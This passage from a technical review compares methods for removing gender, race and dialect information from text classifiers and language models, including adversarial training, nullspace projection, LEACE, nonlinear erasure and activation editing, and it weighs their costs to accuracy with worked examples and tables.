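| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Standard debiasing widened the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the neutral words that make up about 95% of a biography. These words have small gender components, which acted as noise and partly obscured the clear signal from "she" and "his". Because debiasing removed only the noise, the network could detect gender more easily.

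Strong debiasing removes the gender component from every word, including the pronouns. It also gives both words in a gendered pair the same embedding, which is equivalent to replacing them with a placeholder specific to that pair. It narrowed the gap as much as deletion did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Merging the pairs alone reduced the gap to 8.0 points, about half of the full improvement, while removing the gender component alone increased it to 10.3.

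In BERT and later models, a word's representation depends on the words around it, so editing a fixed table of embeddings is not enough. Later methods therefore change the representation of the whole text.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to prevent the model from representing the group in the first place. The network has three parts. An encoder turns the text into a representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, and an adversary tries to predict the group from it. The adversary learns to make fewer mistakes, while the encoder learns to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. The encoder minimises

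L(label) − λ L(group),

where L(label) is the classifier's error, L(group) is the adversary's error and λ sets how much weight hiding the group receives.

Gradient reversal does this in a single training run. A network learns from gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce an error. Engineers insert a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary's weights then change to predict the group better, while the encoder's weights change to make that prediction harder. The layer that Liu and colleagues used to hide race in tweets relied on similar adversarial training.

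An encoder's output can still contain group information even when the adversary trained against it does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) by freezing the trained encoder and training a new probe on its output. Across several tasks, attributes and datasets, the probe did substantially better than chance on the same data on which the adversary had failed. A likely reason is that the encoder only had to make the current version of the adversary fail, while the new probe had time to train on an encoder that no longer changed. They advised against relying on adversarial training to remove an attribute.

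Even a newly trained probe can miss information that remains in the representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a simplified version of its erasure method. With this version, neural-network probes predicted the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, was still about 80% accurate. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in the representation, the neural networks could predict the attribute too, so the information had been present in a form that was hard for them to learn. For their main results, the researchers therefore ran ten probes of two types and reported the most accurate one.

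### Removing a direction

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. It trains a linear probe, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The probe's weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1. The method removes that direction from every representation x,

x′ = x − (w · x)w,

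then trains a new probe on the result and repeats the process until a probe does little better than chance.

A made-up example with two numbers per text shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews by women and men, with these representations:

| Review | Original | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, positive | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
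| Woman, negative | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Man, positive | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Man, negative | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The second number is 1 for women and −1 for men, so the linear probe that separates the groups by the widest margin uses only that number. The probe's direction is (0, 1), and projecting it out sets the second number to zero.

The first number still partly reveals gender, because women's reviews average 1 and men's average −1. A probe that guesses "woman" for any value above 2 is right 75% of the time. A second round would remove this number too, and the sentiment with it. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, so the method can run for many rounds before none are left. But the losses can add up, and Jourdan and colleagues tested versions that removed between 200 and 750 of the 768 dimensions. The NLPGuard study and Panda and colleagues'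 experiment found very different losses in accuracy, which suggests that the loss depends on the set-up.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the repeated rounds. Its name stands for "least-squares concept erasure", and it has a closed form, which means that a developer can calculate the edit directly from averages and covariances. With two groups, the edit is

x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

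where d is the difference between the two groups' average representations, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together.

In the example, d is (2, 2), and the formula subtracts the second number from both numbers. Each woman's review then has the same representation as the man's review with the same sentiment. The edit removes all information about gender and leaves sentiment perfectly readable, while nullspace projection needed a second round that removed both. LEACE can preserve sentiment fully here because sentiment and gender are uncorrelated in the data.

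LEACE edits the representations so that both groups have the same average. A linear probe trained to minimise its error then gives every text the same score, which happens only when the averages are equal. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, women's texts lie at −2 and 2 on some line and men's at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe gives every text a 50% chance of being by a woman, but a nonlinear probe that checks the distance from zero identifies the group every time.

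Whether this matters depends partly on how language models represent identity. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared linear probes with small neural networks on eight datasets and a wide range of models, from BERT to models with 7 billion parameters. Overall, the linear probes did as well or very slightly better. The neural networks did better on two datasets, online comments labelled for toxicity and tweets labelled by dialect. Much of the research on withholding uses these kinds of text. The dialect result is less certain because training failed for many of the models.

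Linear erasure doesn't necessarily remove all of a concept, even one that a linear probe can find. Jourdan and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies with four models, including RoBERTa and T5. Linear probes could no longer detect gender afterward, but a two-layer network still could.

TaCo, their own method, splits the representation into 20 components and estimates how much each one affects predictions of gender and of occupation. It then deletes the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation. The components they found in RoBERTa illustrate why a clean separation is difficult:

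- One had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and reflected words such as "she" and "his".
- Another had 16% for gender and 12% for occupation. It reflected occupations with a large gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer.
- A third had 12% for gender and 33% for occupation, and mostly concerned professors.

Deleting the first component reduces accuracy only slightly. Deleting the second removes information about both gender and occupation, and keeping the third leaves some information about gender in place. Jourdan and colleagues argue that no model can recover what they delete. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones can still reveal gender.

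Newer methods target any form of statistical dependence. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure that, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent. It uses a series of small networks to gradually lower the dependence between the representation and the group while trying to preserve other information. In their tests on BERT, the best earlier method left a probe 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether they had fine-tuned the model. Obliviator brought the probe down to roughly chance, but often with a large loss of accuracy.

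Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder e compresses the representation x into a code, and a decoder d has to reconstruct x from the code and the group label c. The two networks minimise

average ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c).

The first term rewards keeping information in the code, and the second penalises the code's dependence on the group. The decoder receives the group label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The classifier then uses only the code.

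Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the group, the code retains everything except the group. The proof assumes that the rest of the text's content is unrelated to the group, which is false wherever there are proxies. In a simulation, they gradually strengthened the link between one part of the content and the group. As they did, the method still hid the group and kept the rest of the content, but it lost more of the linked part.

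### The limit on what erasure can achieve

If the correct label is correlated with the attribute, an accurate prediction reveals something about the attribute. Someone who knows only that a biography describes a nurse can guess that the nurse is a woman and will usually be right. Jourdan and colleagues calculated that guessing gender from occupation alone is right at least 62% of the time in the biographies. The counts for each occupation in Prost and colleagues' paper give almost the same figure, 62.7%. If a probe can't predict gender from a representation with at least 62% accuracy, no classifier can predict every occupation correctly from it.

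Suppose 80% of one group's texts have a positive label and only 20% of another group's, and the groups are the same size. If a representation is independent of the group, any classifier that uses it must call the same share of texts positive in both groups. Call this share q. The classifier then mislabels at least |0.8 − q| of the first group's texts and at least |0.2 − q| of the second's. The average of the two is never below 30%, so accuracy can't exceed 70%, however good the classifier is. More generally, if the shares are p₁ and p₂, the highest possible accuracy is

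1 − |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

Complete erasure therefore equalises the share of positive predictions across groups, whether or not the groups really differ. It does not guarantee equal error rates, which is consistent with Parikh and colleagues' finding that removing group information can widen gaps in error rates. A team that wants only equal true and false positive rates needs a weaker condition, that the representation reveals no more about the group than the correct label does.

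The results on the biographies suggest that the last stage of erasure reduces occupation accuracy the most relative to the gender information it removes. Simai and colleagues edited BERT representations from which a probe could predict gender 99.4% of the time, according to Akbari and colleagues' measurements. With a shorter training run, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.4%, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.5% to 76.3%. A longer run brought the probe down to 54.7%, about a point above always guessing the more common gender, but reduced occupation accuracy to 72.3%. Lowering the probe's accuracy by those last six points reduced occupation accuracy about as much as the first 39 had.

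Part of that loss in accuracy is unavoidable, because the second representation reveals less about gender than the correct occupation does. But much of the loss in earlier work came from the methods themselves. At a probe accuracy of about 56%, Simai and colleagues' method kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, while Obliviator kept it at only 56%, or 61% when it could use the occupation labels during erasure.

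### Sentiment in tweets labelled by dialect

Researchers often test erasure on a set of tweets labelled as happy or sad. The protected attribute is race, but the race labels distinguish African American English from standard American English, so in practice the methods erase dialect. Fairness here means a small demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier predicts each sentiment.

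With BERT representations and a parity gap of about 0.03, or three percentage points, the results from October 2026 were:

| Method | Uses sentiment labels for erasure | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simai and colleagues | No | About 69% |
| Obliviator | No | About 60% |
| Obliviator | Yes | About 67% |

About 55% of the tweets are happy, so a classifier that always answered "happy" would be right 55% of the time. The earlier method's 60% accuracy was only about 5 points above that baseline, so it had removed most of what made the classifier useful. The newer method's 69% is about 14 points above it.

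Akbari and colleagues measured 75.4% accuracy on the same kind of tweets, which gives a rough baseline for accuracy before erasure. They used DeepMoji, an older network trained to predict emojis, and balanced the two dialects within each sentiment. If BERT starts at a similar accuracy, reducing the parity gap to 0.03 lowers accuracy by about six points with the new method and 15 with the old one.

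Very little dialect information remained after erasure. Three types of probe predicted the dialect with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy, close to the 63.1% that always guessing the more common dialect would give. A statistical test detected no dependence between the edited representations and dialect in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but it did in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000. With the unedited BERT representations, the same test detected dependence in every sample, even those of 1,000 tweets.

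How much accuracy is lost to erasure depends heavily on the data used to set it up. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment and then ran Obliviator, without sentiment labels, until a probe predicted the dialect with only 55% accuracy.

| Share of African American English among happy / sad tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
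|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 0.38 | 0.07 |

With balanced tweets, erasure lowered accuracy by less than a point and removed most of the parity gap. With the strongest skew, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, because dialect and sentiment nearly coincide in such data and removing one removes much of the other. Accuracy before erasure fell slightly as the skew increased, which suggests that the test tweets were less skewed than the training tweets, since otherwise dialect would have helped to predict sentiment. If so, much of the loss was avoidable, and developers who can balance the data before erasing a concept should do so.

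### Erasing without group labels

All of these methods require information about which group each training text belongs to, which many organisations don't collect or aren't allowed to use. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way around this. The study used answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where many users describe themselves in a short profile. The classifier had to predict whether other users had rated an answer as helpful.

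Their method, H-SAL, looks for directions in the answers' representations that vary together with the representations of the authors' profiles. If xᵢ represents the i-th answer and hᵢ its author's profile, the method calculates

Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ,

and uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the k directions in x that are most strongly related to the profiles. It then removes these directions by projection. Shao and colleagues removed 50 and compared the results with SAL, an earlier method that does the same with group labels. The figures below are averages over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They show the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, which for the five countries is twice the standard deviation of the rates.

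| Attribute and community | No erasure | With group labels | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, Super User | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

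For country, profiles worked about as well as labels or better, but accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. One reason may be that a profile includes places, employers and qualifications, and so contains more information than a single label. The comparison also favours profiles because H-SAL removed more directions than SAL. However, removing 50 random directions hardly changed the country gaps, so the choice of directions mattered.

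The evidence for gender is much weaker. The largest reduction was on Mathematics, where an already small gap fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points. On Super User, which had the widest gap, erasure using profiles reduced it from 11.6 to 10.4 points, but removing random directions reduced it to 10.7. The classifiers were only 54% to 59% accurate before erasure, compared with 50% for guessing, and Shao and colleagues had to infer gender from display names. H-SAL doesn't need group labels to set up the erasure, but testing it still requires them.

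### Instructions and activations in large language models

The simplest way to withhold identity from a large language model is to tell it in the prompt to ignore race and gender. This is withholding only in a loose sense. The information remains in the prompt and in the model's activations (the representations it computes at each layer), so the result depends on whether the model follows the instruction.

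Karvonen and Marks compared instructions with erasure in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the signals of race and gender in the applications. They tested leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open-weight models such as Gemma 2 27B.

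Karvonen and Marks found that a simple anti-bias instruction, which had seemed to eliminate bias in earlier studies, failed when they added realistic details to such tests, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. Any bias favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, as in the résumé experiment that Knowledge at Wharton described. The models could also infer an applicant's group from subtle cues such as the college attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

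For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. They used a simple artificial dataset to find directions associated with race and gender, and applied a technique called affine concept editing while the model was running. If h is an activation and u a direction of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (u · h − m)u,

where m is a neutral value. Nullspace projection sets the component along the direction to zero, whereas this edit sets it to m, which keeps the activation closer to the values that the model normally works with. The remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models' general performance hardly changed.

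Nonlinear probes can often recover a concept after linear erasure, but a linear edit still worked here because it only had to stop the model from using the information in its decision, which is easier than hiding it from every possible probe. However, the test compared interview rates for applications with different identity signals and had no correct decisions to check them against, so it could not show whether the edited models identified qualified applicants from each group equally well. The commercial models in the study are also more than a year old.

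More thorough edits can damage the text that a model writes. Simai and colleagues used their encoder and decoder to change the gender signal in the activations of Llama 2 7B. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the unedited model, rose from 2.3 to 9.0 when they replaced the activation at every step, because small reconstruction errors accumulated. It rose only to 2.5 when they kept the original activation and added the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two genders. Errors don't accumulate this way in a classifier, because it produces a single label for each text.

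Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals. An employer that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can write instructions but normally can't change the activations. For that employer, removing names and other cues before the application reaches the model is more dependable, though some leakage remains.

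## What it costs in accuracy on sentiment and emotion tasks

Withholding identity information can lower a classifier's accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. The effect depends heavily on the test set, because an identity term that improves predictions on one collection of texts may cause errors on another.

### One mask, two test sets

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 short reviews, half of them positive. The wording is clear in 600 reviews, and the classifier always labels these correctly. The other 400 are vague, and their wording indicates the correct label only 70% of the time. Every review also mentions whether its writer is a woman or a man.

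In the training data, women wrote 80% of the negative reviews and men wrote 80% of the positive ones, so guessing a review's sentiment from the writer's gender is right 80% of the time. Guessing from the wording of a vague review is right only 70% of the time, so the classifier learns to use gender when a review is vague.

| Test set | Correct labels with gender words | Correct labels after masking |
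|---|---|---|
| Same skew as the training data | 600 + 320 = 920 (92%) | 600 + 280 = 880 (88%) |
| Balanced | 600 + 200 = 800 (80%) | 600 + 280 = 880 (88%) |

Masking costs four points of accuracy on the skewed test set and gains eight on the balanced one, although the two classifiers are the same in both rows. More generally, let s be the share of texts that the classifier decides by the identity term. Among those texts, let r be the share in which the term points to the correct label, and w the share in which the remaining wording does. Masking then changes accuracy by

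s(w − r).

In the example, this is 0.4 × (0.7 − r), so masking improves accuracy on any test set where gender predicts the correct label less than 70% of the time.

Masking also changes the kind of error. On the balanced test set, the unmasked classifier makes 200 errors, all of which follow the skew, because it labels vague praise by women as negative and vague complaints by men as positive. The masked classifier makes 120 errors, of which half follow the skew and half go against it.

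A four-point loss in accuracy on skewed data is a real loss if the classifier will be used on texts with the same skew. Often nobody knows whether it will, since a skew can come from how the training data was collected. Reporting accuracy on only one kind of test set is therefore incomplete.

The example leaves out two complications. Proxies let a masked classifier keep part of its shortcut, so its accuracy falls or rises less than in the example. Masking can also remove part of a text's meaning, which lowers accuracy on balanced and unbalanced test sets alike.

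### Masking in toxic comments and reviews

In *fairBERTs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested masking under nearly the same conditions as the example. They made two heavily skewed training sets, one of online comments and one of Yelp reviews, and tested on balanced data.

| Training texts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 3,482 | 518 |
| Harmless comments | 800 | 4,200 |
| Positive reviews | 6,900 | 1,100 |
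| Negative reviews | 1,100 | 6,900 |

For the comments, the columns show the gender mentioned in the text, and raters labeled both gender and toxicity. A classifier that called every comment about women toxic and every comment about men harmless would have been right on 85% of the training comments. It would have been right on only half of the test comments, because the test set had 500 comments in each of the four categories.

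Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on these texts. They masked gender words either in the training texts alone or in both the training and test texts. They also tried Garg and colleagues' pairing penalty and a new method of their own. The new method trains a network to add a small change to each text's representation so that an adversary can't predict the gender but the classifier can still predict the label. One version also trains on copies of the texts with the gender words swapped.

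The table shows BERT's results on toxicity, including the parity gap in toxic labels between comments about women and those about men. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, assuming that the gap follows the training skew. With 2,000 test comments, an accuracy of 93.3% means about 135 errors. A gap of 0.067 between two groups of 1,000 means that errors following the skew outnumber the others by 67, so 101 errors follow the skew and 34 do not.

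| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Errors following the skew | Errors against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.3% | 0.067 | 101 | 34 |
| Masking in training | 91.4% | 0.048 | 110 | 62 |
| Masking in training and testing | 89.1% | 0.024 | 121 | 97 |
| Pairing penalty | 89.1% | 0.016 | 117 | 101 |
| fairBERTs without swapped copies | 92.9% | 0.023 | 83 | 60 |
| fairBERTs with swapped copies | 90.7% | 0.009 | 98 | 89 |

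Full masking cut the parity gap by almost two thirds but lowered accuracy by four points. It narrowed the gap in an undesirable way, by adding errors mainly on the side that had been better off. As the last two columns show, errors that followed the skew rose slightly, while errors that went against it almost tripled.

RoBERTa did a little better. Full masking lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.4% and its parity gap from 0.114 to 0.037. By the same calculation, errors in the direction of the skew fell from 137 to 124, while errors in the opposite direction rose from 23 to 87.

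Gender is useless as a shortcut on a balanced test set, so giving it up can't explain the four-point loss. Masking more likely hurt the classifier by removing meaning. Gender words often show whom a hostile comment attacks, and a sentence that insults women may look harmless once a placeholder replaces "women". The unmasked classifier also relied on gender far less than the one in the made-up example, so it had little to gain from masking. Li and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they did not separate these two explanations for the loss.

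The comparison with fairBERTs suggests that much of the accuracy loss was avoidable. Without swapped copies, fairBERTs reached about the same parity gap as full masking and lost less than half a point of accuracy. Full masking automatically passes a word-swap test, but about 10% of fairBERTs' labels still changed when the gender words were swapped.

### Why the Yelp result says little

Masking did not appear to reduce accuracy on the reviews. BERT's accuracy was 99.2% without masking, 99.3% with masking only in training, and 99.2% with masking throughout. The parity gap was 0.016, 0.015 and 0.013, respectively.

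An accuracy of 99.2% on 1,500 test reviews means about 12 errors, so no method could have raised accuracy by more than 0.8 points. The change in the parity gap amounts to about two reviews.

This ceiling arose because the sentiment labels came from a model rather than from people. Li and colleagues used a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained for sentiment on tweets, and kept only reviews for which its confidence was above 0.85. The classifiers in the experiment therefore had to reproduce the labels of a very similar model on reviews it had labelled with high confidence. The filter had removed most of the vague or sarcastic reviews, for which a classifier is most likely to rely on gender.

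Without masking, practically all of BERT's 12 errors leaned the same way, since the parity gap is as large as 12 errors can make it. With full masking, about 11 of 12 still did, so something other than the masked words was apparently influencing the borderline cases. Li and colleagues found that BERT relied more on the name "Sally" than on "great" and "lush" when labeling one review.

Greco and colleagues' deletion experiment left more room for a loss in accuracy, but the sentiment classifier's F1 score stayed at 0.96. The experiment did not use a balanced test set, so it can't show whether deletion would have helped on one.

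### Forgetting gender before learning emotions

The clearest evidence that withholding can raise accuracy comes from *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for measuring how much a concept, such as gender, affects a classifier's output. The method requires a version of BERT with the concept removed, which can also serve as a less biased starting point for a classifier.

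Most adversarial methods remove a concept while the model learns its main task, so the two aims compete. CausaLM removes it earlier. Feder and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which BERT continues its pretraining on the texts for the task but does not yet see the sentiment or emotion labels. In this stage, it minimises

L(words) + L(sentences) + L(control) − λ L(concept).

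The first two terms are the errors on BERT's original pretraining tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Including these terms helps preserve BERT's general knowledge of language. L(concept) is the adversary's error, with a minus sign as in ordinary adversarial training.

L(control) is the error in predicting a control concept, which the model should keep. Without this term, the adversary might also erase information that merely correlates with the unwanted concept. When the researchers removed gender, they used race as the control concept, and vice versa.

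After this stage, a probe could predict gender only slightly better than chance, though race remained somewhat easier to detect. The control term protected the control concepts fairly well, but probes for them still lost 2 to 10 points of accuracy across all the experiments.

### An emotion corpus with a known skew

To test the method, the researchers needed training data in which they could control the link between identity and emotion. They started from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad built as a test set. Its sentences are so short and repetitive that a model trained on them could memorise which words go with which emotion.

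Feder and colleagues therefore wrote an enriched version with 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. They added places, times and relatives, as well as emotion words that fit more than one mood. They also wrote 13 filler sentences and, for each mood, made three of them five times as likely to appear as the others, which gave the classifier something to learn besides names and emotion words. Each sentence has one counterpart about a person of the other gender and another about a person of the other race. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has one counterpart about Dan and another about Nia.

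The classifier chose among five moods. The correlation between gender and mood was 0.001 in the balanced version of the data and 0.245 in the strongly skewed version, and the figures for race were similar. The researchers trained the classifier on the skewed version and tested it on balanced data, where using gender or race to predict mood would fail.

The same comparison was run on product and film reviews with two concepts unrelated to identity, adjectives and topics. For adjectives, reviews were removed until positive ones contained a larger share of adjectives than negative ones. For topics, reviews were removed until a topic typical of films was associated with positive reviews.

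| Concept forgotten | Task | Ordinary BERT | BERT with extra pretraining only | BERT after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Emotion | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | Emotion | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Adjectives | Sentiment | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topic | Sentiment | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |

Using an adversary to make BERT forget gender or race removed about three fifths of its errors on emotion. The gain came from the forgetting rather than the additional text, because BERT pretrained on the same text without an adversary (middle column) became slightly less accurate.

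The result for adjectives is the most surprising, because adjectives such as "wonderful" are among the best evidence of a reviewer's opinion. But the adversary only predicted whether a hidden word was an adjective, and did not target the adjective's meaning. This may have weakened BERT's association between a large number of adjectives and praise while leaving much of their meaning intact.

All four comparisons used balanced test data, which favours withholding identity words, as the arithmetic above shows. On test data with the same skew as the training data, the ordinary classifier's shortcut would have made it more accurate, and some or all of the gain from withholding could have disappeared.

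### The gender effect that balanced data left in place

If skewed data cause the bias, balancing the data might make withholding identity words unnecessary. To test this, Feder and colleagues trained ordinary BERT classifiers on data with no skew, a mild skew and a strong skew, then swapped the gender or race in each test sentence.

They measured the swap effect by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the five moods and averaging over the sentences. This counts each shift twice, once for the mood that loses probability and once for the mood that gains it, so an effect of 0.10 means that an average of five percentage points moved between moods.

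The group gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between the groups, added up over the moods.

| Attribute and training data | Swap effect | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| Gender, mild skew | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| Gender, strong skew | 0.210 | 0.003 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Race, mild skew | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Race, strong skew | 0.345 | 0.049 |

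With balanced data, changing the gender still shifted the predicted probability by about four percentage points. Gender and mood were unrelated in the labelled data, so BERT must have learned the association in pretraining, as it probably did with the word "gay" in the toxicity experiments. The effect of race on balanced data was only a sixth as large, so the associations that affect emotion predictions seem to involve gender more than the names that signal race.

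For gender, the swap effect more than doubled between balanced and strongly skewed data, but the group gap was 0.003 in both cases. An auditor who looked only at the group gap would have concluded that the skew did no harm, even though it left ordinary BERT almost five points less accurate on balanced data than the version with gender information removed. One likely reason the two measures differ is that probabilities can change a lot without changing the label, especially when a sentence contains a word like "furious" that almost determines the label.

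The researchers also estimated the effect of gender without swapped sentences, by comparing ordinary BERT's predictions with those of the version with gender information removed. On balanced data, this gave 0.125, reasonably close to the true 0.086. Using nullspace projection instead gave 0.313 for gender and 0.591 for race, where the true effect was 0.014.

A method that changes predictions this much when race hardly affects them is probably removing other information as well. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because nullspace projection has no control concept to protect. They also used the method's default classifier, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. Developers can still use the comparison as an easy check, since accuracy is at risk if withholding a concept changes the output far more than swapping it does.

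### What template sentences can't show

The gains of almost five points come from template sentences, which suit the method unusually well. The name and the pronouns are the only signs of gender in these sentences, and the researchers chose them independently of everything except the mood, so removing gender removes no other information. In real texts, gender correlates with topics, hobbies and ways of writing, some of which help to predict sentiment. On real tweets labelled by dialect, the best recent erasure method still lowered accuracy by about six points, by a rough estimate.

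Feder and colleagues call their own corpus somewhat unrealistic. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the original corpus as a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror". The template fixes the correct label of each sentence, so prejudiced raters can't have distorted it. This makes the corpus good for detecting a model's bias, but accuracy on such sentences is a poor guide to accuracy on what people actually write.

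The problem is worse in an earlier study that reports an even larger gain. In *Towards Socially Responsible AI*, Sen and Ganguly (2020) trained and tested their network on the original corpus. The network sums each sentence's word embeddings and passes the result to a shared layer. From that layer, one output predicts the emotion and others predict stereotyped combinations, such as a fearful woman. Training rewards the network for predicting the emotion well and the stereotypes badly, so the identity words stay in the input but the shared layer should rely on them less.

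| Version | Accuracy on emotion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% |
| Ordinary training with regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting | 86.2% |
| Gender added as a separate input | 79.0% |
| Standard debiased embeddings | 73.8% |
| Trained to fail at gender stereotypes | 94.3% |
| Trained to fail at race stereotypes | 94.0% |
| Trained to fail at both | 91.0% |

Sen and Ganguly's explanation for the gain is the same as the one for the CausaLM results. Gender and race were balanced across the emotions, so any association from the pretrained embeddings could only cause errors. Women also received a fairer share of the "fear" labels. The paper reports 79% for the best ordinary version and 50% for the gender-aware one. It defines these figures as the probability that a woman's sentence is labeled "fear", but a model that applied the label that often could not have been 86% accurate.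 They are presumably the share of "fear" labels that went to women, for which 50% would be correct.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unreliable. The corpus has only 11 templates, and the researchers split its sentences 80/20 into training and test sets, so nearly every test sentence closely resembled some training sentences. A lookup table of emotion words would do very well on such a test, so 86% is a weak baseline. Gender was unrelated to the emotions, so adding it as an input should not have changed accuracy, yet accuracy fell by more than three points. If an irrelevant input can lower accuracy that much, some of the eight-point gain may come from chance differences in training.

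### Down-weighting the easy examples

Researchers have also tried to weaken a classifier's shortcuts without identifying them. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) assume that a classifier relying on a shortcut succeeds and fails in predictable ways. They train a small second network, the success detector, to predict from a text's representation whether the main classifier will label the text correctly. The detector doesn't receive the correct label or any information about identity.

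If the detector gives probability p to what actually happens, the training example counts with a weight of

(1 − p)^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example that the detector predicts with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one with 50% confidence has a weight of 0.25. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from texts on which its success is hard to foresee. When group labels are available, the detector can predict the group instead, and the weighting then reduces the influence of texts that clearly reveal it.

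*MABR*, by Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), extends this idea. It places a success detector on each layer of the encoder and treats examples as suspicious if the detectors predict them with high confidence or the main classifier gets them wrong. It then uses adversarial training to make the representations of these examples indistinguishable from those of the other examples, instead of down-weighting them.

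Both teams classified the mood of dialect-labelled tweets, as the erasure studies did, and used balanced test sets. All the results in the table are for BERT, and the gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rates between the dialects.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orgad and Belinkov** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.9% | 26.7 points |
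| BLIND | No | 76.1% | 24.0 points |
| The same weighting with a dialect detector | Yes | 76.2% | 12.4 points |
| Nullspace projection | Yes | 75.6% | 19.6 points |
| **Yin and colleagues** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.1% | 24.3 points |
| BLIND, repeated | No | 75.9% | 20.2 points |
| MABR | No | 76.6% | 13.7 points |

BLIND lowered accuracy by almost two points and reduced the gap slightly. With DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, it reduced the gap from 27.0 to 24.3 points with no loss of accuracy. But a control version, in which the detector learned from random labels, reduced the gap to 25.3 points. Most of the improvement with DeBERTa may therefore not have come from detecting shortcuts.

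The dialect detector did much better, and Orgad and Belinkov found a probable reason in which tweets each detector flagged. The success detector gave a high probability to 94% of the tweets that the main classifier got right but only 22% of those it got wrong, so it mostly reduced the weight of tweets that the classifier already handled correctly. The dialect detector flagged many of the errors that the success detector missed.

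*MABR* nearly matched the dialect detector without using dialect labels. With RoBERTa, it cut the gap from 26.1 to 12.6 points, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.3%. Running detection on every layer contributed to the smaller gap, which was 16.2 points when Yin and colleagues removed that step.

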